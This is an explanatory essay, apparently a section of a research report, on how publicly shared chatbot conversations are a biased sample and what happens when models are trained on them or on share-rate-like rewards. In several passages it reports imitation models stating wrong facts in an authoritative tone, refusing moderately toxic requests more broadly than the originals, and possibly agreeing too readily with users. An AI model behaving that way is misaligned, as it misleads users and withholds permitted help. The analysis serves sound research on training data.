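Some chats exist only because somebody wanted to post them. A user might ask for the same joke twenty times and publish the best version, or tell the chatbot in advance how to reply and then share only the reply. ChatGPT lets users share a single answer, which makes it easy to leave out the setup.

A screenshot can show a chat that never happened. Zaki and colleagues describe people who make fake social media posts for satire and expect their audience to recognise the joke. Other people may later share the same picture as real. A link to the chat on the chatbot company's own website is harder to fake, but it doesn't show whether the user wanted the answer for anything other than posting it.

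Staging adds chats that people would not otherwise have had, and nearly all of them get published. The user population described earlier held 1,000 chats and published an expected 4.5, of which 2 were amusing. If they also stage five amusing chats and publish all five, staged chats make up only 0.5% of all their chats but 53% of the published ones, and the amusing share of published chats rises from 44% to 74%.

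A staged chat shows what the user thought would get a reaction, but they may not want such answers when they need help. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed often tested ChatGPT with "all kinds of wild things". He wanted a way to keep those conversations out of its training data, because including them "would just make the AI go insane".

### Chats that became public by mistake

People can also share a chat without meaning to publish it. Zhang and colleagues warn that users of the ShareGPT extension may not have expected its website to display their conversations publicly, even though its developers invited visitors to browse them. In one of the 200 ShareGPT conversations the researchers read, a user treated ChatGPT as a therapist. In another, a user pasted in their transaction history from a cryptocurrency platform. A third user wanted help writing a book without anyone finding out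 that AI had written it, a goal that publishing the chat would undermine.

The sample can't show how common such mistakes were, because the researchers deliberately favored conversations in which software had detected a lot of personal information. They compare their use of the chats to security research on leaked passwords. To limit harm, they removed personal details and quoted nothing word for word.

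The ChatGPT chats that turned up in Google in July 2025 are harder to interpret. ChatGPT had offered an option to make a shared chat discoverable by search engines. Some users who chose it may have wanted an audience, while others misunderstood it.

A year later, in July 2026, TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up* reported that at least 200 shared Claude conversations had appeared in Google's results. They included CVs with contact details and a request to draft an unpublished blog post about a cloud security project. Users were told that "anyone with the link" could view a shared chat, but they weren't clearly warned about search engines.

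Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that users who share a conversation make it publicly accessible, and that nobody can guess or discover the links unless people share them. If so, somebody must have put the links where search engines could find them. Someone who was sent a link could have done this, so even a chat found in a public post may have been posted without its owner's permission.

In the model, a user who expects one friend to open a link considers the loss of privacy from one reader. If the page then appears in Google, they lose much more privacy than they accepted. Anyone who treats the chat as evidence that the user was willing to publish it would therefore underestimate how much the user values privacy.

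These chats may still be better evidence of usefulness than deliberately published ones. Someone who sends a chat to one colleague probably expects it to help, and has less reason to care whether a crowd would enjoy it. But these chats are not a random sample of private chats, since the user chose to show them to someone.

### Separating the sharer's taste from the audience's

Nikghalb and Cheng ran into the audience's taste when they first tried to study r/ChatGPT through its 200 most-commented posts. Those posts were mostly about similar, controversial issues, so the researchers switched to a random sample, which turned out to be mostly playful. Both samples came from the same forum and period, so the difference reflects what made people comment more than what made people post. (People don't necessarily enjoy the posts they argue about.)

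Other studies mix posters' preferences with their audience's interests in less obvious ways. Dai and colleagues excluded posts with fewer than two comments and gave more weight to posts with many votes and comments when identifying topics. They didn't use those weights when counting how often each topic appeared, but their results still partly reflect the audience's interests.

Perplexity's view and share counts could help separate the sharers' choices from the audience's. In the earlier example, amusing chats were 2% of all chats but 44% of published ones, and the rest of the published chats were impressive (36%) or routine (20%). If an amusing chat gets 20 views on average, an impressive one 5 and a routine one 2, amusing chats receive 80% of all views. The sharers' choices then account for the rise from 2% to 44%, and the audience's for the rise from 44% to 80%.

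Views also depend on how many people follow the sharer and how long the page has been online. Researchers could account for both with a model such as

$$\log(1 + v_{ij}) = \alpha_i + \beta_x + \gamma \log t_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is the number of views of chat $j$ shared by person $i$, $x$ is the kind of chat, $t_{ij}$ is its age, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random variation. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for how many people usually open that person's links, so $\beta_x$ measures how much more or less popular each kind of chat is among chats from the same person. Yan and colleagues collected Perplexity chats from 4,763 users, an average of 3.6 each, so many sharers should have several to compare. Perplexity gives the date of a chat's last update but not the time of each message, so the chat's age would be approximate.

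Share and view counts could also give clues to motive. A chat with one share and two views looks like something sent to a colleague, while a chat with thousands of views probably reached a public audience. Any difference in success rates between the two groups could reflect how selective the sharers are, as well as what appeals to viewers. But a low view count can also mean that someone meant to entertain a wide audience and didn't reach it.

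The Wayback Machine is more likely to archive publicly linked pages, so ShareChat may be missing many chats with only one or two views, which complicates the comparison. The results also might not apply to other chatbots. Yan and colleagues found that 63.3% of messages to Perplexity seek information and only 1.2% are self-expression, so Perplexity chats may contain too few jokes to measure how much their audience likes them.

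## Models trained to imitate shared chats

Developers who fine-tuned models on ShareGPT trained them to copy every published answer, whether the user had posted it out of admiration, as a joke or as a complaint. People and other models tended to rate the resulting chatbots highly, but they did much worse on some knowledge tests. The best-known experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used models far weaker than today's, so the comparisons between training datasets matter more here than the scores.

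Four tests come up repeatedly.

| Test | What the model has to do | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answer factual questions about things that have Wikipedia articles | Percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answer |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level | Percentage correct |
| MT-Bench | Answer open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, in areas such as writing, role play and mathematics | GPT-4 gives each answer up to 10 points |
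| AlpacaEval | Respond to 805 varied instructions | Percentage of answers that GPT-4 prefers to another model's |

Natural Questions and MMLU have fixed right answers, while scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval depend on the preferences of a judge model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three biases in such judges, which can favour long answers, answers shown in a particular position, and their own answers. In the same paper, strong judges still agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another.

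### High ratings and wrong answers

Gudibande and colleagues trained their imitation models on a mixture they call ShareGPT-Mix. It includes the ShareGPT chats, HC3's answers to set questions, and about 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on two public Discord servers. They fine-tuned three base models, the largest being LLaMA 13B, on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of text.

About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, and GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends. The prompts excluded coding because crowd workers couldn't reliably check it.

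The results on Natural Questions were very different.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ShareGPT-Mix | 10 | 15 |
| Targeted questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

To create the targeted data, Gudibande and colleagues gave ChatGPT a few sample questions at a time and asked it for similar ones, with answers of just a few words. Training on the resulting 6,000 examples closed 36% of the gap between LLaMA 7B and ChatGPT, which scored 31, and 64% of the gap for LLaMA 13B.

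The lower scores after training on ShareGPT-Mix don't necessarily mean that the models lost factual knowledge. For a sample question about the name of the bird in *The Lion King*, the reference answer is "Zazu". A model trained to chat might reply with a full sentence about Zazu, which is right but not an exact match. The targeted data taught the short format as well as the facts, so some of its advantage may come from the format. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect a tension between conversational training and this kind of test. They say in one place that the test included three worked examples and in another that it included none. Without examples, the format would matter even more.

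They also discuss a more worrying explanation. If ChatGPT's answers contain facts that LLaMA never learned, copying them trains LLaMA to state things it doesn't know. This could happen with any answers from a stronger model, published or not. A shortage of questions in published chats is also unlikely to explain the drop, since nearly a third of the mixture came from HC3.

Crowd workers may have missed factual errors because the answers looked right. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, ChatGPT and the imitation model both opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitation model's was completely wrong. A reader who didn't know the subject would have had little reason to prefer either answer.

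### Where the style came from

Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the models' style matched ChatGPT's as they added training data. They also had ChatGPT answer each prompt twice to see how similar its two answers normally are.

| | LLaMA, no fine-tuning | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
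| Uses a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, with nearly all of the increase in the first 20 million tokens, while lists took longer to learn.

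Showcase bias could in principle have made the tone more authoritative, since people might prefer to publish answers that sound sure of themselves. But the last column shows that there was almost no room for it to do so. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the original chatbot's answers have some trait, and users are $r$ times as likely to publish those answers as the rest. From the selection formula, the fraction of published answers with the trait is

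$$p_{\text{pub}} = \frac{rp}{rp + 1 - p}.$$

ChatGPT's answers to these prompts were authoritative 98% of the time, and nobody had chosen them for publication. Even if users were ten times as likely to publish an authoritative answer as any other, selection would raise that share only to 99.8%. Imitating ordinary ChatGPT answers is therefore enough to explain the 41-point rise.

Sharing could have a much larger effect on a rare trait. If users were again ten times as likely to publish an answer with the trait, a trait found in 10% of the original answers would appear in 53% of the published ones. It would therefore be a sign of showcase bias if an imitation model showed some trait more often than the chatbot it copies, on the same prompts.

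None of the measures in the table shows a clear overshoot, but they are not designed to find one. For example, the list measure covers only prompts where ChatGPT used a list, so it would miss extra lists in responses to other prompts. The imitation models also copied ChatGPT imperfectly, which could hide a small overshoot. The other data in the mixture would have diluted any effect of sharing.

LLaMA models trained on ShareGPT produced toxic text less often than ChatGPT, the model they were imitating, when Wang and colleagues tested them on ToxiGen, which tries to provoke hateful text about different groups of people. ChatGPT produced toxic text 27.7% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and 2.5% for the one with 13 billion. Both LLaMA models had rates over 80% before fine-tuning.

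If a model trained on shared chats produces less toxic text than the chatbot it imitates, that is a reason to suspect that users kept toxic chats to themselves, but not proof of it. The effect was even stronger in models trained on GPT4-Alpaca, which consists of GPT-4's answers to machine-written prompts, with no user choosing which to publish. Those models produced toxic text 3.9% and 1.2% of the time, compared with 10.6% for GPT-4 itself. Wang and colleagues think the imitation models learned to refuse anything moderately toxic, while the originals balance refusal against helpfulness.

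### ShareGPT against eleven other datasets

In the broadest of the early comparisons, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 13B separately on 12 datasets and gave each model six tests. The table shows five of the datasets. In Open Assistant, people wrote both the prompts and the answers. CoT contains worked solutions to reasoning problems, and Baize contains conversations generated by ChatGPT. AlpacaEval here compares each model with Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The last column is calculated from all the others except AlpacaEval.

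| Fine-tuning data | AlpacaEval | MMLU | Coding | Maths | General reasoning | Multilingual questions | Average | Average without AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.3 | 28.6 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | – | 33.6 |
| ShareGPT | 70.5 | 49.3 | 34.1 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 42.0 | 36.3 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 63.1 | 46.9 | 36.6 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 37.6 | 32.5 |
| Open Assistant | 58.1 | 43.3 | 31.9 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 36.9 | 32.6 |
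| CoT | 6.0 | 44.2 | 23.7 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 33.9 | 39.5 |
| Baize | 21.9 | 43.7 | 28.7 | 10.0 | 38.7 | 33.6 | 29.4 | 30.9 |

ShareGPT had the best average of the 12 datasets, 42.0, but came first on only one of the six tests, AlpacaEval. Without that test, CoT would lead with 39.5 and ShareGPT would come second with 36.3. ShareGPT's average would still be 2.7 points higher than with no fine-tuning, mainly because the maths score nearly doubled.

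These results are hard to reconcile with those of Gudibande and colleagues, who found no improvement on any of their benchmarks, including MMLU and a coding test. Wang and colleagues found a 7-point gain on MMLU for a base model of the same size. One difference is that Gudibande and colleagues put five solved examples before each MMLU question, while Wang and colleagues put none. Without examples, a base model may not give the kind of answer the test requires, so fine-tuning can look more useful than it is.

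This can't be the whole explanation, because Zheng and colleagues also used five examples in their LMSYS-Chat-1M paper, and Vicuna scored 7.4 points higher on MMLU than the Llama 2 model it was built from.

Training LLaMA 13B on ShareGPT raised its TruthfulQA score from 23.6% to 60.0%, a larger gain than any of the other 11 datasets produced. TruthfulQA tests whether a model can give useful answers without repeating common misconceptions. So although imitation models can be confidently wrong about trivia, imitation doesn't make models less truthful on every test.

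The worst result was on the multilingual test, TydiQA, which covers 11 languages and supplies a passage containing the answer. Fine-tuning on ShareGPT lowered the 13B model's score by 12.7 points and a 65B model's by 25.2. Wang and colleagues suspect that models forget languages when their fine-tuning data contains little or no multilingual text. If so, sharing could be part of the cause, because most people who published ShareGPT chats wrote in English.

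Open Assistant is a reason for doubt, because training on it caused a drop of 9.8 points even though *WildChat* reports that only 56% of its turns are in English. Part of the drop may instead come from the scoring, which compares the words in the model's answer with those in a reference answer. If the reference is one word and the model gives it in a twelve-word sentence, the answer scores only 15%.

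### Why long answers win ratings

Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the AlpacaEval scores of the 13B models they compared and the average number of different tokens in each model's answers. That average alone could have been used to predict a model's score quite accurately.

The correlation could arise because GPT-4 favors long, varied answers regardless of quality, or because some datasets train models to give answers that are both fuller and better. For example, a model trained on exam-style data may answer a request for a travel plan in four words, and a judge would be right to mark that down. Wang and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 is merely counting tokens, but they conclude that its preferences don't necessarily reflect ability alone.

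Comparing models of different sizes supports that conclusion. A 13B model trained only on ShareGPT scored 70.5 on AlpacaEval, while the 65B version of Tülu, trained on ShareGPT and six other datasets, scored 61.8. But the larger model did better on MMLU (59.2 to 49.3) and in maths (59.0 to 27.0).

Judging answers one at a time also revealed differences that GPT-4's comparisons had missed. On AlpacaEval, a 7B Tülu model scored 48.6 and a 65B model trained only on human-written data scored 43.4. But the 65B model appeared to do better when Wang and colleagues had 18 expert annotators mark whether each answer was acceptable, meaning that it did what the user asked without significant errors or repetition.

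A newer version of AlpacaEval tries to correct for length. In simplified form, the correction assumes that the probability of winning a comparison is

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(\theta + \phi d),$$

where $d$ is how much longer the model's answer is than its rival's, $\phi$ is how strongly the judge favours length, and $\theta$ is the model's advantage apart from length. The length-controlled win rate is $\sigma(\theta)$, the predicted rate if both answers were equally long. For example, if a model's answers are one unit longer than its rival's, $\phi$ is 0.5 and the model wins 70% of the time, its length-controlled win rate is 59%. The correction removes the advantage of length but not that of a confident tone or a tidy list.

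Length also confounds the comparison between ShareGPT and Baize, which would otherwise be useful because no user picked Baize's ChatGPT answers for publication. ShareGPT's AlpacaEval score is more than three times Baize's, but its answers are also nearly seven times as long, so little of the gap can safely be attributed to users' choices.

### Chats that nobody picked for publication

Three studies allow a closer comparison. Each used the same base model for two sets of chats from real users, and only the ShareGPT chats were included because somebody had published them. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

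| Study | Test | Model trained on ShareGPT | Model trained on unpicked chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WildChat* | MT-Bench | 6.13 (Vicuna) | 6.35 (WildLlama) |
| Zheng and colleagues | MT-Bench | 6.17 (Vicuna 1.5) | 6.03 (HighQuality-7B) |
| Zheng and colleagues | MMLU | 49.8 (Vicuna 1.5) | 47.7 (HighQuality-7B) |
| *Magpie* | AlpacaEval | 9.7% | 14.6% |
| *Magpie* | MMLU | 66.0 | 66.0 |

The *WildChat* team made WildLlama by training Llama 2 7B on its own log with Vicuna's code and settings, which removes one common source of differences between the two models. The Vicuna model in the comparison was presumably version 1.5, which also starts from Llama 2, because its score of 6.13 is close to the 6.17 that Zheng and colleagues report for that version.

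WildLlama's lead of 0.22 points is small. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, each with a follow-up, so the lead amounts to about 35 points spread over 160 answers. When GPT-4 compared the two models' answers directly, it preferred WildLlama's 31% of the time and Vicuna's 20%, and rated the rest as ties. *WildChat* reports that WildLlama was particularly good at role play and coding. Its strength in role play fits the many stories and role-play chats in WildChat, but its strength in coding does not fit the small share of coding chats.

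WildLlama may have benefited from the mix of models that wrote its training answers. GPT-4 wrote the answers in about 24% of all WildChat conversations, but WildLlama's training data stops in July 2023, and the share up to then could be higher or lower. ShareGPT also mixes answers from different models, in unknown proportions. If WildLlama was trained on more GPT-4 answers than Vicuna was, it could have outperformed Vicuna even if sharing made no difference.

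In the paper on LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues created HighQuality-7B by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 45,000 of the log's conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It scored slightly below Vicuna on both tests, but was trained on 33 million tokens, compared with Vicuna's 370 million. They concluded from this result that the log's prompts are similar in quality to ShareGPT's.

That elevenfold difference may be less of a disadvantage than it seems. In the experiment by Gudibande and colleagues, LLaMA needed only 20 million tokens to pick up all of ChatGPT's authoritative tone, and ratings from crowd workers soon stopped improving as the training data grew. If a judge responds mainly to style, its ratings might barely reflect whatever Vicuna learned from the other 337 million tokens.

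HighQuality-7B also imitated a different chatbot. The log has fewer than 15,000 conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, so if they were the only OpenAI models on the website, about two thirds of the training conversations were with Claude. Zheng and colleagues also warn that LMSYS-Chat-1M may contain questions from MMLU and MT-Bench. The website's users were largely hobbyists and researchers testing models, who might well have tried benchmark questions. Any overlap could have raised HighQuality-7B's scores.

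The largest gap is in *Magpie*, where Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 112,000 ShareGPT conversations and, separately, on 652,000 from WildChat. Before correcting for length, the win rates were 7.2% for ShareGPT and 10.6% for WildChat. The paper's standard errors imply a margin of error of about 2.4 points for the difference, so the 3.4-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

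On tests with fixed answers, however, the two models scored almost the same, with 66.03 and 65.95 on MMLU and 48.67 and 48.75 in grade-school maths. WildChat added something that improved the judge's ratings but that these tests did not measure.

WildChat had almost six times as many conversations as ShareGPT, and the choice of judge may also have favoured it. AlpacaEval's judge was a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which also wrote the answers in 12.7% of the conversations in WildChat's full release. The share may differ in the smaller release that Xu and colleagues used. The usual copies of ShareGPT were made in spring 2023, before that version existed. A judge that favours its own answers would probably also favour a model that had learned to write like it.

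*From Real to Synthetic* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the ShareGPT half of this comparison with a copy containing about 62,000 conversations. The length-controlled win rate was 9.1%, close to the earlier 9.7%, so the low score wasn't specific to one copy. The paper's WildChat figure, 14.62%, is identical to the one in *Magpie* and seems to have been carried over rather than measured again.

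Zhu and colleagues also list a score of 5.2% for Chatbot Arena Conversations, a set of 33,000 chats from LMSYS's website. Nobody picked those chats for publication either, but training on them gave a lower score than training on ShareGPT, so using unpicked chats doesn't guarantee a better imitation model. A likely reason for the lower score is that many of the answers, which come from 20 different models, were weaker than ChatGPT's.

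Selecting chats doesn't have to make a model worse. Zhu and colleagues pooled seven datasets, including ShareGPT and WildChat, and removed near-duplicates. They then had a model check each opening prompt against seven criteria, such as complexity, creativity and relevance to the real world, and kept the 29,000 prompts that met all seven. A model trained on this selection, called RealQuestions, scored 16.8%, higher than a model trained on over 20 times as many WildChat conversations. They had replaced the original answers with newer ones, which may account for some of the improvement.

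### Newer ways of training on real chats

Recent studies of real chats mostly no longer treat the logged answers as examples to imitate. *WILDCHAT-50M* (2025) contrasts WildChat's authentic conversations with its own approach of generating synthetic conversations in very large numbers. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns real users' queries into templates and uses them to produce training examples on the scale of a model's initial training.

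Any showcase bias in the prompts would carry over to this kind of training. Templates taken from published chats would produce many variations on the requests that people like to show off, and few on everyday requests, such as help with a landlord's email.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, also use the rest of the conversation. A user's next message often shows that an answer was wrong or ignored an instruction, and a model that sees this message can often improve its answer. Their method trains the model to give the better answer without seeing that message. Training on WildChat this way improved scores on standard tests of alignment and instruction following without making other abilities worse.

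A method that learns from users' objections can make use of the bad answers they object to, whereas ordinary imitation copies bad answers along with good ones. Objections don't seem to be scarce in published chats, though they would be if people published only successes. Biswas and Lin found that users challenged answers somewhat more often in ShareChat than in WildChat.

### The missing control

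None of these experiments compares published and unpublished chats from the same people. When a model trained on ShareGPT differs from one trained on WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M, the difference reflects sharing as well as the users, the chatbots that wrote the answers, the amount of data and the cleaning. These effects can also cancel out, so the small gaps on MT-Bench could mean that sharing hardly matters, or that Vicuna's larger training set offset real harm from sharing.

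A good control would use chats from people who publish some of their chats and let researchers use the rest. The researchers would train one model on the published chats and another on an equal number of tokens from the same people's unpublished chats, all from the same chatbot version. Matching the two sets by type of request would reduce the effect of topic, so any remaining difference between the models would be mostly due to which answers people chose to publish.

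A simpler experiment, which needs no private chats, could test only whether people select which answers to publish. Researchers could take the opening prompts from published chats and have the same version of the chatbot answer them again. They would then train one model on the published answers and another on the new ones. Because the prompts would be identical, a consistent difference between the models would suggest this selection.

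In the birthday-poem example, where users publish witty poems nine times as often as plain ones, the model trained on published answers would write witty poems half the time, and the other model only 10% of the time. The experiment would need a chatbot version that is still available, with the same hidden instructions and settings that users had. It would work best for the first answer in each chat, because later prompts depend on the chatbot's earlier answers.

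Until someone runs such an experiment, researchers can only ask whether each problem also appears in models trained on data that no user chose to publish. Confident errors probably do, because ChatGPT's ordinary answers already have an authoritative tone, which a weaker model can copy without having the knowledge behind it.

The gap between ratings and knowledge also appears when users have no say in what goes into the training data. Xu and colleagues had Llama 3 models write both the prompts and the answers for a dataset of 300,000 conversations. A model trained on the version written by the smaller Llama 3 model reached a length-controlled win rate of 22.0% on AlpacaEval, well ahead of models trained on ShareGPT and WildChat. But a model trained on a filtered set of the same size from the same source scored slightly lower than both on MMLU.

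A model trained on published chats might agree with users too readily if people tend to publish answers that take their side. It might joke when the user wants a plain answer, or handle a question about a worrying blood test badly because few people publish such chats. The tests used here would be unlikely to reveal these problems. MMLU and Natural Questions don't measure tone, and MT-Bench and AlpacaEval reward answers that appeal to a judge, so they might even score a model higher for habits it picked up from showcased chats.

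## Models trained to win upvotes and shares

Training a model to imitate examples that people chose has the same result as training it on a reward for being chosen, at least when both kinds of training work perfectly, even though imitation has no score to maximise. Developers who fine-tune a model on published chats are therefore optimising for whatever gets chats published, whether or not they mean to.

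### The share rate as a reward

In reward training, developers usually want a model that scores well without drifting too far from the model they started with. Let $p(a \mid q)$ be the original model's probability of giving answer $a$ to prompt $q$, $\pi(a \mid q)$ the new model's probability, and $r(q,a)$ the reward. Training then tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[r(q,a)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p).$$

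The first term is the average reward. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/p)$ over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they differ more. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

Rearranging the objective gives $\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where

$$\pi^*(a \mid q) = \frac{p(a \mid q)\, e^{r(q,a)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

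$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one and doesn't depend on the new model, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. If the reward is $r = \beta \log s(q,a)$, where $s$ is the share rate, then $e^{r/\beta} = s$. The best model then gives each answer with probability proportional to $p(a \mid q)\,s(q,a)$, which is the distribution of published answers given by the selection formula.

In the birthday-poem example, users publish witty poems nine times as often as plain ones. Copying the published poems therefore has the same effect as giving witty poems a reward $\beta \log 9$, or about $2.2\beta$, higher than that of plain ones.

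Training on an explicit reward can change a model's answers more than imitation can. Halving $\beta$ while keeping the same reward effectively squares the share rates, so the nine-to-one advantage becomes 81 to one and 90% of the poems are witty. A reward model can also score answers that nobody has published, including strange ones that happen to score well, whereas perfect imitation only changes how common the existing kinds of answers are.

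### Filtering more than once

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are showy and users publish showy answers twice as often as plain ones. A model that copies the published answers is showy 18% of the time. If users publish that model's chats in the same way, and a developer trains the next model on those, the odds of a showy answer double again. After $t$ rounds, the fraction of showy answers is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 2^t}{0.1 \times 2^t + 0.9}.$$

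This calculation assumes that every model copies its training chats perfectly and that no fresh data enters the loop. The table also shows the results when part of each round's training data is unfiltered chats from the original chatbot.

| Round | Published chats only | 10% unfiltered chats | 50% unfiltered chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | 47% | 40% | 20% |
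| 5 | 78% | 63% | 23% |
| 10 | 99% | 81% | 25% |

The fraction levels off at 25% when half of the data is unfiltered and at about 82% when a tenth is. A little unfiltered data therefore keeps plain answers from disappearing but still leaves them rare.

The example also assumes that users keep preferring showy answers two to one. They might not, because people tend to post novel things, and an answer that everybody gets is no longer novel. If the share rates became equal, the amplification would stop. Each round also requires people to publish chats with the newest model and a developer to train on them, but real chatbot development is much less orderly.

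### Picking from several outputs

Ferbach and colleagues analysed a loop of this kind in which the user sees $K$ outputs and keeps one, as on Midjourney. The user keeps output $x_k$ with probability $e^{r(x_k)}$ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all $K$ outputs. Training on the kept outputs multiplies the probability of each output by a factor always below $K$. As $K$ grows, this factor approaches $e^{r(x)}$ divided by its average, and $t$ rounds of picking and retraining become equivalent to a single round of reward training with $\beta = 1/t$.

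The effect is weaker when $K$ is small, because users have to keep one output even if all of them are plain. Suppose 10% of outputs are showy at first, and $e^r$ is twice as high for them as for plain ones. One round raises their share to 13% if users pick from two outputs and 15% if they pick from four. As $K$ grows, the share approaches 18%, the same as when users decide on each chat independently and are twice as likely to publish a showy one.

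Ferbach and colleagues proved that, without fresh data, the average of $e^r$ rises every round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K} \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(e^r)}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward the original model can reach. Progress therefore continues as long as some outputs are better liked than others. In the end, all the outputs have the top reward and the model has lost everything else it used to produce.

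They tested this with an image generator pretrained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes such as planes and cats. In each of ten rounds, the model made 50,000 pictures, a simulated user kept 2,500, and the model trained on those. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the picture showed a plane, the model eventually produced almost only planes.

In a second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class. This reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the class proportions became increasingly uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Similarly, if people published whichever chatbot answers sounded most certain, a model retrained on them might shift towards the kinds of claims that are easiest to state with certainty.

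Mixing in real pictures kept the class proportions roughly even, while the average reward still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues proved matching results for training that includes real data in every round. The average of $e^r$ stays above its starting value. The model also stays within a fixed distance of the real data, as long as picked outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the training mix, where $K$ is the number of outputs each pick is made from. In the CIFAR-10 run, users kept only one picture in 20, which seems to put the limit at 1/20, but picked pictures made up a third of the mix. The limit is therefore probably stricter than necessary.

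Real data helps less when the people choosing the outputs are hostile. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated users who deliberately chose pictures to steer the model away from what others preferred. Adding a limited amount of real data didn't undo the damage. Chats that people publish as complaints could cause a milder version of the same problem.

### When tastes change and models mix

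Ferbach and colleagues kept users' preferences fixed, while Wei and colleagues let them drift towards whatever the model currently produces. Without reference data, any kind of output can then take over completely if it starts common enough and close enough to people's tastes. Wei and colleagues call this effect "winner lock-in". In the fixed-taste example, showy answers win from any starting point, but with drifting tastes, plain answers could win because the chatbot began with so many of them.

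With enough reference data in each round, the system ends up in the same state wherever it starts. Wei and colleagues use this to find the cheapest mix of reference data that guarantees a certain level of variety. They tested the method on image models and on GPT-2, a small early language model, trained on news text.

Chatbots also learn from one another's outputs, as Vicuna did from ChatGPT's. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studied two models that train on a mixture of real data, their own outputs and each other's. For a single model, more human curation always brings the outputs closer to what its users want. With two models, more curation can move the outputs further from what users want. This is because curation changes the first model, which changes what the second one learns, and the second model's outputs then return to the first one's training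 data.

This theory applies to any rule for picking outputs, so we can't use it to determine which qualities make people more likely to publish a chat in practice. The closest experiments use votes, likes, reactions or simulated audiences, and each differs from sharing in ways that affect the result.

### Votes on answers

The closest experiment in form is a small one by Zheng and colleagues. They used users' votes to select 39,000 conversations with open models from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and trained Llama 2 7B to imitate them. The resulting model, Upvote-7B, scored 5.86 on MT-Bench and 45.0 on MMLU. HighQuality-7B, trained on conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from the same dataset, scored 6.03 and 47.7.

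Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the weaker answers of open models, and the scores fit this explanation. Upvote-7B's gain over the untrained Llama 2 was 92% of HighQuality-7B's on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades, but only 49% on MMLU. HighQuality-7B was also trained on longer conversations, averaging about 730 tokens compared with 490 for Upvote-7B.

Because the two models learned from different chatbots, comparing them doesn't give an estimate of the votes' effect. To estimate it, Zheng and colleagues would have needed a third model, trained on 39,000 randomly chosen conversations with the same open models. Voting for an answer also differs from publishing it, because the voter doesn't have to think of an audience or give up any privacy, and loses nothing by choosing a dull but correct answer.

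### Votes from Reddit readers

Votes on Reddit do come from an audience. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, a 2022 paper, describes an early reward model that gave a comment 10 points if it predicted a positive score and none if it predicted a negative one. The exact number of votes didn't count, because a comment in a large forum can collect far more votes than an equally good one in a small forum.

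Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset that Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta released in 2022, solves the same problem by comparing comments on the same post. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes it as 385,000 pairs of human-written comments from 18 forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. A comment counts as preferred only if it has the higher score and appeared later than the other comment. Older comments have had more time to gather votes, as *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains, so an earlier comment's higher score may just reflect its age.

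According to *VPO* (2024), a Reddit comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one. A share count has no equivalent of a downvote, so a comment that 500 people like and 500 people hate would look popular by its shares but not by its Reddit score. The pairs also show which answer lost. Published chats include neither downvotes nor losing answers.

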